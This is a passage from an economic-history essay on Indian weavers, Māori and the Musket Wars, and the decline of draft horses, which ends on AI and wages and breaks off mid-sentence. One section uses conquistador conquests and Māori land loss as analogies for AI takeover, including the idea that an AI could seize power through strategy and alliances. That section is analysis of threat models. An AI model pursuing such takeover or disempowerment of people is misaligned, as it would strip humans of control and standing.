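Policy could have done more for weavers than for spinners. Broadberry and Gupta estimate that by about 1820 British cloth at the port cost 43 per cent as much as its Indian equivalent. Before freight, closing that gap would have taken a duty of about 130 per cent, which was high but not unheard of, given what Britain had recently charged on Indian cloth. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Britain's 4 per cent share of the Indian market a decade later. Freight and inland transport may have offset much of the price advantage, or the coarse cloth that most Indians wore may have differed too much from what Lancashire made. In either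 case, a lower duty might have given weavers several more decades, though Indian buyers would have paid more for their cloth.

It is harder to say whether India would have built many more factories if it had controlled its own tariffs. Nagar argues that the colonial state did not block industry and that Indian firms faced much the same laws as British ones. He points instead to Indian cotton mills' use of more workers per machine. But he also notes that the large cotton industries of France, Russia and the Americas relied on protection, which India lacked until the 1920s. Broadberry and Gupta add that American tariffs secured the home market for American mills but did not make them competitive abroad for long.

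Japan is the most useful comparison. Treaties with Western powers kept its tariffs low for most of the late nineteenth century, but it built a cotton industry that later competed with Lancashire, so low tariffs alone can't explain why India did not. Unlike India, Japan governed itself, and its government bought British machinery and set up model mills in the 1880s. Even if India's government did not block industry, as Nagar says, it could still have done much less for it than a government that answered to Indians.

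## Māori and the musket

Māori are descended from Polynesians who reached New Zealand in about 1300. Unlike the Indian spinners, who lost their work to machines that other people owned, Māori took up European technology themselves. Between 1800 and 1860 they adopted muskets, potatoes, sailing ships, flour mills and writing. By 1900 they had lost most of their land and made up about a twentieth of the country's population.

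At the start of this period Māori had no common government. Each person belonged to a tribe (*iwi*), and tribes traded, intermarried and fought with one another. In 1815 a European visitor met a chief named Te Puhi who had beaten an iron bar into a *patu*, the short club that Māori warriors carried. *The Musket Wars*, on the New Zealand government website NZHistory, gives this as an example of Māori adapting European materials to their own needs.

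Muskets were not much use at first, because traders sold old ones that took a long time to reload. In about 1807 Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, took some into battle and lost to Ngāti Whātua, who had only traditional weapons but had planned their ambush well.

Potatoes may have changed Māori warfare more than muskets did. Only men could grow *kūmara*, the sweet potato, because of the rituals involved, but women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also yielded more food per hectare. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, explains in *The musket-wars period* that potatoes gave men more time to fight and gave tribes a surplus to carry on long campaigns or sell for guns. NZHistory reports that the historians Angela Ballara and James Belich think potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets.

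### Why every tribe needed guns

In 1820 a musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Te Ara's *Musket costs*. European ships mostly called at the Bay of Islands, in Ngāpuhi territory, which gave Ngāpuhi a near monopoly of the gun trade (Hepburn-Roper, 2022, *Firearms on the fringe of empire*). In 1821 their leader Hongi Hika came back from a voyage to England and Sydney with about 300 muskets, which would have cost 60,000 baskets of potatoes at the local price. Over the next six years Ngāpuhi defeated tribes as far south as Rotorua, even when those tribes retreated into their fortified villages, or *pā*.

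After that, no tribe could safely go without muskets. Two neighbouring tribes without muskets would both be better off staying that way, since muskets take months of work to obtain and give no advantage if both sides have them. But if only one tribe buys them, the other may lose its land and its freedom. Each therefore has a reason to buy muskets whether or not the other does, and both end up poorer and no safer. Tribes did try to avoid fighting. In *Musket wars*, Watters mentions diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and flight.

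Tribes sold pigs, potatoes, timber and flax fibre to pay for guns. DigitalNZ's *The Musket Wars 1818* adds fish, preserved human heads and sometimes women. The essay *Flax/Harakeke* estimates that the 102 tons of flax exported from Kapiti Island in 1830 were worth about 255 muskets, or 0.4 tons of flax per musket. Ngāpuhi made captives from one campaign grow crops that helped pay for the next. Some Māori starved while traders' ships took on pork and potatoes, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*.

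The advantage disappeared as guns spread. Hepburn-Roper used shipping lists in Sydney newspapers to show that traders sent more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand during the 1830s. That was about one for every four or five Māori, probably enough for most adult men. Tribes also rebuilt their pā for gunfights, with trenches to shoot from and bundles of green flax to deaden enemy shot. Te Papa, the national museum, dates uneasy truces between the tribes to around 1830. Muskets therefore seem to have done the most damage in the 1820s, when there were fewer of them but some tribes had many more than others.

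Lee, Passivirta and Zentefis (2026), in *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies*, offer a theory of when weapons bring peace. Deadlier weapons deter attacks, but they also shorten lives, which gives people less reason to invest in their livelihoods. If the returns on investment are high, deterrence is the stronger effect. If they are low, people stop planning for the future and fight more, which Lee and colleagues argue happened when traders brought guns to West Africa. Their main cases don't include New Zealand, but trade with Sydney was booming as the fighting in New Zealand died down, which is what they would predict. But exhaustion and disease also helped to end the wars, so this is weak support for the theory.

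### How many people died

Nobody counted the dead in the Musket Wars. Te Ara puts them at around 20,000, including indirect deaths, and some popular accounts go as high as 40,000. *The Musket Wars*, from the public broadcaster RNZ, gives an estimate of 50,000 people killed, injured, enslaved or displaced, out of about 100,000.

The demographers Pool and Kukutai estimate in *Taupori Māori* that 4,000 Māori a year died from all causes between 1810 and 1840, perhaps 700 of them because of war. That makes 21,000 war deaths over thirty years, roughly the usual estimate. But they think introduced diseases such as influenza and measles mattered more.

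Their own figures make it doubtful that disease did more harm than war before 1840. They put Māori life expectancy before European contact at about 30 years. A stable population of 90,000 to 100,000 with that life expectancy would have 3,000 to 3,300 deaths a year. An extra 700 deaths a year from war would explain most or all of the rise to 4,000. The figures are too rough to prove that war did more harm.

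Estimates of Māori population loss also depend on how many Māori there were to begin with. Pool and Kukutai accept the figure of 100,000 that James Cook's expedition suggested in 1769. *Is a Māori contact‐era population of 100,000 too low?* (Chapple 2024) checks that figure against population densities in six New Zealand districts and in comparable societies elsewhere. If 100,000 is too low, the population fell further before 1840 than most accounts say. In the NZ Herald, Chapple points to evidence of a great epidemic in about 1808 and argues that nobody has shown that war or disease did little damage in those decades.

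### The conquest of the Moriori

Moriori lived on Rēkohu, the largest of the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of the mainland. They shared Polynesian ancestors with Māori but had outlawed killing centuries earlier. In 1835 about 900 people from two mainland tribes from Taranaki, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived with guns on a European ship. Better-armed enemies had driven many people in Taranaki from their land.

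Moriori numbered about 1,700. Their elders met to discuss the invasion and decided to keep their law against killing. The invaders killed around 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By the early 1860s only about 100 Moriori were left.

The colonial government later set up a Native Land Court, which settled claims according to who had held the land in 1840. The court therefore treated the conquest of 1835 as ownership, and in 1870 it awarded the conquerors more than 97 per cent of the islands. The musket helped Ngāti Mutunga recover from the loss of their home, but it was a disaster for Moriori, who had never joined the arms race.

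### Mills, ships and newspapers

Māori took up peaceful technologies just as readily. Missionaries opened a school in 1816 and printed the New Testament in Māori in 1837. Many people learned to read from other Māori. Some estimates suggest that half of Māori adults could read by the mid-1840s, though nobody tested their reading.

By the 1850s tribes in Waikato and the Bay of Plenty were growing wheat, grinding it in their own water mills and shipping flour to Auckland. William Swainson, a former attorney-general of the colony, described one group of districts where about 8,000 Māori had 3,000 acres of wheat, four water mills, 96 ploughs and 43 coastal trading vessels in 1857. Two Waikato men sailed to Vienna in 1859, learned printing there and came home with a press. Supporters of the new Māori King used it to publish a newspaper.

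A visitor judging adaptation by skill and enterprise would have been impressed by Māori farms and mills, but within a decade the government confiscated the land that many of them stood on.

### The Treaty and the land

In 1840 about 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. Nearly all of them signed the Māori text, which promised that chiefs would keep authority over their lands and gave the Crown only "governorship", where the English text gave it sovereignty. There were about 40 Māori for each Pākehā (European settler), so many chiefs had little reason to expect that the government would soon rule them, but by 1860 the two populations were equal.

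The Treaty gave the Crown first claim on any land that Māori sold, and for much of the next two decades the Crown allowed no other buyers. A sole buyer can pay very little, as Bengal's weavers had found with the East India Company. In 1848 the Crown bought a huge area of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for £2,000. Pool and Kukutai report that 65 per cent of New Zealand had passed out of Māori ownership by 1860, nearly all of it by purchase.

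Fighting between Māori and the Crown began in the 1840s. Māori did well in some battles, and in 1845 British troops lost about 40 men in a failed assault on a pā at Ōhaeawai. In 1858, partly to stop land sales, several tribes chose a king, Te Wherowhero, who had led the Waikato tribes in the Musket Wars. The government invaded Waikato in 1863, and Britain eventually sent more than 10,000 soldiers. Māori could seldom keep more than 2,000 men fighting, because the same men had to plant and harvest crops.

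The defenders also depended on Europeans for ammunition. They had learned to use muskets expertly but had no factories to make gunpowder, and the government restricted its sale. At Ōrākau in 1864, some ran so short of lead that they fired peach stones. The government then confiscated more than a million acres in Waikato alone. Other tribes had fought on the Crown's side.

### A population falls and recovers

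| Year | Māori population | Share of New Zealand's population |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | about 100,000 | 100% |
| 1840 | 70,000–90,000 | about 98% |
| 1858 | about 60,000 | about half |
| 1896 | 39,854 | 5% |
| 1996 | 524,031 | 14% |
| 2023 | 978,246 | almost 20% |

In 1881 the scientist Alfred Newman wrote that the disappearance of Māori was "scarcely subject for much regret". Ten years later James Carroll, a Māori politician, predicted that their numbers would recover, and they did. Māori doctors led public health campaigns from about 1900, and later governments provided free health care and better housing. Te Ara's *Māori population change* gives Māori women's life expectancy as 25 years in 1891, 65 in 1966 and 77 in 2014.

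The census figures are not strictly comparable. The 1896 figure comes from Riddell's *'Improving' the Māori* (2000), which notes that enumerators classified 5,762 people as "half-castes" living either as Māori or as Pākehā. Other sources, such as maorilanguage.info's *FAQ about Māori Population*, give 42,113 for the same year, probably because they include the "half-castes" who lived as Pākehā. The 2023 figure, reported in Waatea News' *Census shows future Māori* (2024), counts everyone who reported Māori ancestry. This wider definition explains some of the growth since 1896, but only a small part of the more than twentyfold rise.

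### Whose adaptation?

Whether a single tribe counts as having adapted depends on the date. In 1840 the Waikato tribes looked like winners. They had held off Ngāpuhi and, according to Keane's *Musket wars*, driven other tribes from their land. By 1865 they had lost most of their own land. Ngāti Toa fled from Waikato in 1821, then used muskets to take Kapiti Island and much of the northern South Island. In 1846 the governor seized their leader, Te Rauparaha, and held him without trial, and the tribe sold large areas of land while he was a prisoner.

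New Zealand did very well as a nation, with an average income by 1900 that was close to Britain's and among the highest in the world. But 95 per cent of the people in that average were settlers or their descendants. In Britain, the workers of 1800 had died, but largely their own grandchildren had taken their place in the national average. In New Zealand, most of the people who enjoyed the higher income came from families that had lived on the other side of the world in 1800.

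For Māori as a whole, population has recovered best. Incomes rose after 1945, when many Māori moved to the cities for factory work, but job losses in the 1980s hit them especially hard, and their average earnings are still lower than other New Zealanders'. In 2012–14, life expectancy for both Māori men and Māori women was about seven years lower than for non-Māori. Political standing has recovered less. In 1867 Parliament created four Māori seats, when proportional representation would have given them about fourteen. Māori have gained much more political influence since then, but they are now a minority in a country their ancestors controlled.

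### Disease and settlers

Weapons were only part of the cause of these losses. After 1840 disease clearly killed far more Māori than war did, and it would have spread even if no one had sold them guns. Ballara thinks the Musket Wars would have happened even without muskets, because tribes had old grievances to avenge, but that guns made the wars more destructive.

Disease alone does not explain why Māori lost their land. In Fiji, measles killed perhaps a quarter of the population in 1875, just after Britain took control. But few Europeans settled there, the colonial government restricted land sales, and Indigenous Fijians still own more than four-fifths of the land. The contrast with New Zealand suggests that the number of settlers, and a government that served them, mattered more than disease.

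Land loss also made disease worse. Pool and Kukutai find that child deaths rose sharply in each region after Māori there lost their land, and took decades to fall. Of Māori girls born in the 1890s, 40 per cent died before their first birthday. So the population figures partly reflect the loss of land, even though most of these children died of infections.

Muskets may have helped Māori keep control for longer, since Britain needed an army to take Waikato. But muskets could not stop tens of thousands of people from arriving by ship, or one tribe from selling land that another wanted to keep.

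### Conquest as a precedent for AI

Some writers on AI use European conquests to think about whether an AI system could take over the world. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an AI might not need to be stronger than everyone else combined to do so.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within three years had overthrown the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men when he captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

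Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary but not enough. He doubts 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He suggests the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of invading unfamiliar places. An AI might likewise succeed with somewhat better software and judgement.

The main objection, from Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, was that smallpox had wrecked both American empires, and that a society that loses most of its people may lose its ability to act together. Kokotajlo answered that the Spanish would still have faced enormous odds, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He added that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three history books.

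He is right that Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage and found local allies before smallpox struck. But by then the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of their capital, and he captured it only after the epidemic. Afonso's case avoids this problem, but he took ports rather than empires.

Local allies also complicate the argument. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 Indigenous ones, so his force was tiny only if we count the Spanish alone. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo made these alliances central to his account and described conquest as persuading people to obey. Respondents pointed out that Indigenous peoples sought allies for their own wars, and that the Spanish left many local rulers in place for years. This makes early Spanish control look weaker than a list of conquests suggests.

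Other comparisons with Cortés need further assumptions. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* acknowledges that its comparison assumes people fail to align AI with human aims and that several AIs compete.

Māori had largely closed the gap in muskets by the mid-1830s, but they still lost control of New Zealand over several decades, mostly through migration, land sales and legislation. This precedent is closer to gradual disempowerment than to the sudden takeovers Kokotajlo describes. It also suggests that people could become very good at using AI and still lose their standing, especially if they depend on someone else to supply the AI.

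The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could be safe among more capable AIs if both live under laws that the AIs need for dealing with one another. Māori had a version of this protection, because the Treaty promised them the rights of British subjects and the settlers also relied on property law. But the settlers' parliament could change the law, and in 1877 the chief justice dismissed the Treaty as "a simple nullity". The Treaty still gave later generations a basis for claims. In 1995, 132 years after the invasion of Waikato, the Crown apologised to the Waikato tribes and agreed to a settlement of NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what the confiscated land was worth.

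## Draft horses and the engine

Draft horses, which pulled ploughs, carts and coaches, could not fight as Māori did for their land, or even petition London as Indian cloth merchants did. Their owners decided how many of them there would be. American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). The economist Wassily Leontief and others have used this decline as a warning about human workers. But the decline came only after steam engines had been at work for well over a century, and for much of that time they increased the demand for horses.

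### How railways made work for horses

Some people in eighteenth-century England already feared that canals would greatly reduce the number of horses needed for haulage, because a horse on a towpath can pull about 50 times as much as a horse with a cart. An economist's essay, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, points out that cheap transport led people to send far more goods. It is hard to say whether more horses worked along the canal routes afterwards, but the country as a whole needed at least as many as before.

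Railways competed with horses more directly. *A horse-drawn society* (2008), a history of Victorian transport, reports that 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, before the railway opened. A year later there were four, and by 1833 there was one. Doncaster, a staging post on the road north, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after five years with a railway.

But trains ran only between stations, so horses had to take people and goods the rest of the way. The more the railways carried, the more of this local work there was. The usual estimate, from Thompson's *Nineteenth-Century Horse Sense* (1976), is that the number of horses in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The number in commercial passenger transport rose from 103,000 to 464,000, and the number pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000.

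Prices rose too. In 1872 one railway company paid £54 17s for a type of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier. If horses had multiplied only because they had become cheaper to breed, their price would have fallen. The historian David Edgerton (2008) notes that as late as 1924 Britain's largest railway company owned 10,000 locomotives and 10,000 horses.

Farms also used more horses. England had 733,000 farm workhorses in 1871 and 844,000 in 1901, according to statistics on the historical website Vision of Britain. New mowers and harvesting machines saved human labour, but horses still had to pull them.

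Hand-loom weavers had a similar boom when machines made yarn cheap. In both cases a machine took over one stage of a job and created more work at the next stage. The horses' boom lasted longer, and a horse could change jobs more easily than a weaver. The owner of an unwanted coach horse could sell it to an omnibus company, so until about 1900 there was usually good work for it elsewhere.

### Tractors and motor vehicles

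Unlike the steam locomotive, the petrol engine could eventually do nearly all of a horse's jobs, including short trips. It replaced horses in towns first. Horses pulled 77 per cent of the traffic entering the City of London in 1911, but less than 1 per cent by about 1950. The United States had 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925.

Farms took longer because the first tractors could do only a few jobs. The huge machines of the 1900s could plough, but they could not weed between rows of corn without crushing it. Henry Ford's Fordson, a small mass-produced tractor, appeared in 1917. The Farmall of 1924 was the first that could work among row crops, and it could also drive the machinery it towed. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

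The animal counts below come from the Census of Agriculture, as given in *Horses and Mules* by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The other columns come from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23% | 65% |
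| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 3.0 million | 72% | 97% |

How far tractors had replaced draft animals by 1940 depends on the measure. In that year 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and fewer than 5 per cent had a tractor and no animals. The rest had neither, and many of them probably hired a neighbour's tractor. Yet tractors already supplied almost two-thirds of the pulling power, because large farms had bought them first and one tractor could replace several horses. Someone who counted only farms could easily have thought that horses had a secure future.

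In 1915 a tractor manufacturer's sales booklet assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs, and for the next 25 years this looked right.

### Which figures to believe

Accounts of the decline disagree, mostly because they count different animals. *Less Horses*, a 1944 newspaper item, puts the peak for horses on American farms at 21.4 million in 1915 and the peak for mules at 5.9 million in 1925. Horses and mules together peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The figure of about 26.5 million that some writers give for 1915 also includes mules. The number of animals old enough to work, meaning those aged three or more, peaked at 20.7 million in 1923.

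*Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the fall from the peak at 70 per cent by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. The census also shows a 70 per cent fall between 1920 and 1950, but it shows an 88 per cent fall by 1959, so the paper's 85 per cent is slightly low for farm animals.

The census shows that the number of American horses fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950, from 18.9 to 7.6 million, and USDA's separate annual estimates show about the same fall. The AI researcher Andy Jones has written that 90 per cent disappeared in that period, but a fall of nearly 90 per cent took forty years. The difference matters because a horse lives for about twenty years. If 90 per cent had gone in twenty years, many horses would have had to die early, whereas over forty years most of the fall could happen through breeders producing fewer foals.

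### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

The principle of comparative advantage, usually credited to David Ricardo, gives economists a reason to expect that a worker will stay useful even next to a machine that does everything better. A worker has a comparative advantage in the job where using that worker means giving up the least other output.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* tests the principle on a horse. Suppose a horse can either plough 1 acre a day or do 5 ton-miles of haulage (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it forgoes 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, and the horse forgoes only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

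A farmer with one of each has 3 acres to plough a day and can sell any haulage that is left over.

| | Ploughing | Haulage for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor only | Tractor 3 acres | 20 ton-miles |
| Horse hauls | Tractor 3 acres | 25 ton-miles |
| Horse ploughs | Horse 1 acre, tractor 2 acres | 30 ton-miles |

If the horse ploughs, the farmer has 10 more ton-miles to sell than with no horse, and 5 more than if the horse hauls. So far the principle holds, and the horse has useful work to do.

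But the horse has to eat. If haulage sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in an extra $1 a day. The farmer will keep it if its upkeep costs 90 cents a day, but will do better without it if upkeep costs $1.10. A farmer can use comparative advantage to decide which job to give a horse he already has, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will pay for the horse's upkeep.

The example also leaves out the cost of the driver. The farmer must pay someone to walk behind the horse all day to plough one acre, when the same person on a tractor could plough five. *Horses on Farms Today* (Evans, 1951), a study of farms in the English Midlands, put the hourly cost of a man with a horse at about three-fifths that of a man with a tractor. If the tractor works five times as fast, an acre ploughed by horse costs three times as much, so a horse can be a bad bargain even if its feed is free.

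For some jobs the horse was still cheaper. A tractor was hardly any faster when a farm worker was taking fodder to cattle and stopping every few yards. The horses in Evans's survey spent 62 per cent of their working hours carting and only 8 per cent ploughing, mostly in awkward corners.

### Why cheaper feed only slowed the decline

The tractor also made horses cheaper to keep. A working horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915, feeding the horses and mules on and off American farms took 93 million acres, more than a quarter of all harvested cropland. As their numbers fell, demand for hay and oats fell too, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930.

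Horses also became cheaper. By 1925 a grown horse sold for less than half its 1915 price, after inflation. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only about 1 per cent of farms had a tractor that year, but horse prices had already halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South. Cheap horses gave southern farmers a reason to put off buying a tractor.

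None of this saved the horse, partly because feed was only part of its upkeep. On the farms Evans surveyed in 1949–50, food and grazing made up 69 per cent of the cost of keeping a horse, and looking after it another 24 per cent. The rest went mainly on shoes and vets. Suppose the horse's 90 cents a day in the earlier example consists of 60 cents for feed and 30 for everything else. If the spread of lorries then halves the price of haulage, and the price of feed halves too, the horse brings in 50 cents a day and costs 60, so the farmer should still sell it even though feed has fallen in price as much as haulage.

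Looking after horses took a great deal of labour across the country. The USDA estimated that by 1944 the tractor was saving American farms 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with the years around 1920. Feeding, grooming and otherwise caring for animals accounted for 760 million of those hours, almost half.

Cheap feed also had a drawback, because the horse's main product was crops. When the price of oats fell, a horse was cheaper to feed, but the oats it had helped to grow were worth less.

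Keeping horses also became less practical as other people gave them up, even though the animals were as strong as ever. Evans found that many English farmers stopped using horses because the village blacksmith had retired and nobody nearby could shoe them. When a horse-drawn seed drill wore out, the farmer usually replaced it with one that only a tractor could pull, which left the horse with less to do. A reader of the horse employment essay made a similar point about towns, where people rebuilt the roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse.

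Affection slowed the change. Olmstead and Rhode note that many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. But the historian Matthew Lowenstein says in a Hoover Institution interview that people did not value horses enough to keep setting aside vast areas of land to feed them. By 1960, feeding horses and mules took only 5 million acres of American cropland.

### The foals that nobody bred

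The decline began with breeders. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a foal to that age. Their ratio is similar to Tobin's q, which economists use to predict when firms will invest in new equipment. A breeder can make money by raising a foal when the ratio is above one, but when it is below one, buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising one.

The ratio fell sharply in the early 1920s, and breeding fell with it. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10 per cent drop in the ratio reduced the number of foals, relative to the number of horses, by 7 to 9 per cent. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions and donkey sires as a decade before. In 1931 USDA warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to maintain the population.

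The average age of draft animals on farms rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. In England and Wales the number of foals on farms fell by 80 per cent between 1939 and 1950, while the number of working horses fell by 48 per cent.

Slaughter became important later. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) gives yearly slaughter figures for federally inspected plants, which mostly made dog and cat food.

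| Year | Fall in the number on farms | Slaughtered | Slaughtered as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 314,000 | 19,000 | 6% |
| 1945 | 663,000 | 78,000 | 12% |
| 1948 | 850,000 | 304,000 | 36% |
| 1952 | 886,000 | 357,000 | 40% |
| 1956 | 381,000 | 185,000 | 49% |

The last column gives slaughter as a share of the fall in numbers, not as a share of all deaths. If 15 horses in a herd of 100 die in a year and 10 foals are born, the herd shrinks by only 5. If 2 of the dead horses went to a slaughterhouse, they equal 40 per cent of the fall in numbers but only 13 per cent of the deaths. But the table leaves out animals killed outside federally inspected plants. These plants slaughtered about 3.4 million horses and mules from 1940 to 1958, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million.

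Horses in towns may have fared worse. The number of American horses kept off farms fell from 2.1 million to 380,000 in the five years after 1920, much too fast for old age to explain. Owners must have sold many of them to farms and had many others killed.

A farm horse already working when the tractor arrived may have had an easier life than a hand-loom weaver in the same position. Weavers had to work longer hours as their pay fell, but owners often put underused horses out to grass. Two-thirds of the American farms that used horses or mules in 1956 worked them for fewer than ten days that year. One group of six horses in Evans's survey averaged 77 hours of work each in a year.

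The next generation is harder to compare. The young women who would have become operators found other jobs when telephone companies stopped hiring beginners, but once breeders stopped producing foals, there were no young horses to move into other work.

### The horses that remain

The number of horses in America has recovered somewhat since 1960, though the size of the recovery depends on who does the counting. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* compares three estimates from around 2000. The 2002 farm census counted 3.7 million horses and related animals on farms. A 1999 USDA survey, which also included animals kept off farms, found 5.3 million. The American Horse Council Foundation estimated 9.2 million horses in 2003, which would be about a third of the number in 1910.

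People now keep almost all of them for riding, sport and company. In most of the jobs that remain, such as racing and giving pony rides, customers specifically want a horse, so a better machine would not replace it.

The average horse today is probably better off than the ones that pulled ploughs and omnibuses, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. Hauling heavy loads through city traffic was hard and often dangerous. The farm statistics of 1918 recorded how many horses there were and what they sold for, not how often they were lame, hungry or beaten. Horses are herd animals, so a modern horse that spends most of the day alone in a stable may suffer in a way that a horse in a plough team did not. A racehorse can break a leg, and an owner who tires of a riding horse can sell it to someone who treats it badly.

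Even knowing how average welfare changed would not settle whether horses as a species did well. Suppose 25 million draft horses had an average welfare of 2 on some scale, and 5 million riding horses have an average of 6. The average has tripled, but the total has fallen from 50 million to 30 million. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters. Someone who cares about the total will think the world lost something when breeders stopped producing foals whose lives would have been worth living. Someone who cares only about how individuals fare will reply that no horse was harmed by never being born. If most draft horses had lives that were not worth living, both would welcome the decline.

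Population size alone is therefore as poor a measure for horses as it was for enslaved Americans. But average welfare can also mislead, because it can rise as the number of animals falls, without any animal's life improving.

The standing of horses did not change. In 1918 a breeder decided whether to produce a foal based on the price of grown horses, and today an owner decides based on whether he wants another horse to ride. There were more horses when people needed them, and horses may be more comfortable now that people keep them because they like them, but people still decide where horses live, whether they breed and often when they die.

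## Whether human workers could go the way of the horses

Economists began comparing workers with horses while American farmers were still getting rid of their last draft animals. In a 1965 book on automation, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked what had become of the horses. His answer, as recounted by the economics blog Digitopoly (2019), was that horses existed in large numbers only because people had work for them, so their numbers fell soon after demand did. The number of human workers need not fall in the same way, but that is not entirely reassuring, because people still need food when nobody wants to hire them, and they compete for whatever work is left.

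Wassily Leontief used the horse as a warning for human workers. American unemployment had passed 10 per cent in 1982, and he saw a "chronic increase" from one business cycle to the next. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that unemployment has mostly stayed far below its 1982 level since then. The median real wage has not fallen, though the essay adds that it has hardly risen since 1979.

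In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark argued that every English horse could have stayed in work at a low enough wage after the petrol engine arrived, but that this wage would not have paid for the horse's feed. For human workers too, whether jobs pay enough to live on matters more than whether they exist.

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) explains why earlier fears about machinery mostly did not come true. The machines of the early nineteenth century could do only a limited number of the things people do. They also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, while new products created new industries. As for the future, the paper calls it "nonsensical" to think that computers could have a comparative advantage in everything. This is right by definition, since a machine that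 is relatively better at one job must be relatively worse at another. But horses were still replaced once their ploughing was worth less than their upkeep, even though they had a comparative advantage in it.

Their history also switches from one unit to another. They write that the children of displaced hand-loom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators. They also write that the weavers' decline was largely over in one generation, but that was a weaver's entire working life.

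Economists usually argue that machines make goods cheaper, so consumers have money left over, and their spending creates jobs for the people the machines displaced. In *What would “peak human” look like?*, the economist Brad DeLong pointed out that someone in 1910 could have said the same about jobs for horses. He thought people had done better than horses because every machine from the potter's wheel to the jet engine needed a human brain to control it, and he feared that computers would end that need.

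### Steady progress and sudden replacement

In *Horses*, a short talk from 2025, Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argues that machines can improve steadily for a long time and then replace a worker suddenly. Engines got about 20 per cent better each decade for two centuries, and for most of that time horses were unaffected. Chess computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Yet by his account a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90 per cent ten years later.

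His examples are imprecise. On the Elo scale, going from an expected score of 90 per cent to one of 10 per cent takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at 50 points a year. Steam engines did affect horses, by creating more work for them, and a different kind of engine eventually replaced them. But he is right that a machine slightly worse than a worker may change very little, while a slightly better one may change a great deal.

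Jones's best evidence is his own job at Anthropic. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new employees. Then the company's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80 per cent of the questions he used to get had disappeared, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. When answers became easier to get, people asked far more questions, just as cheap rail transport led them to send more goods. The extra goods created work for horses, but Claude answered the extra questions itself. Jones says this was only part of his job, and few workplaces would adopt Claude as readily as the company that makes it.

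In The Atlantic in 2026, the journalist Annie Lowrey suggested that office workers ask whether they are coal or a horse. Infobae's *Cómo saber si tu empleo puede resistir a la inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises her argument. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because cheaper power had more uses. Likewise, a worker who is like coal becomes more sought after as technology improves. Lowrey thinks people cope better than horses because they can change jobs. More than half of American workers were in farming in 1880, compared with about 2 per cent now.

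That record is about families more than individual workers. In a longer summary on the Greek news site myportal.gr, Lowrey's farmers go to work in factories, their children become skilled tradesmen and their grandchildren become teachers. Those changes take three generations, but an office worker who wonders whether she is coal or a horse is asking about her own job.

The comparison with coal is not very comforting either, because oil and gas eventually replaced it, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Demand for horses also grew for decades before engines replaced them. Demand for human workers could therefore grow for now, and they could still be replaced later.

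### How wages could fall below the cost of living

Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that human wages could eventually fall too low to live on. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work and tasks that nobody has invented yet.

He starts with a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L) and capital (K):

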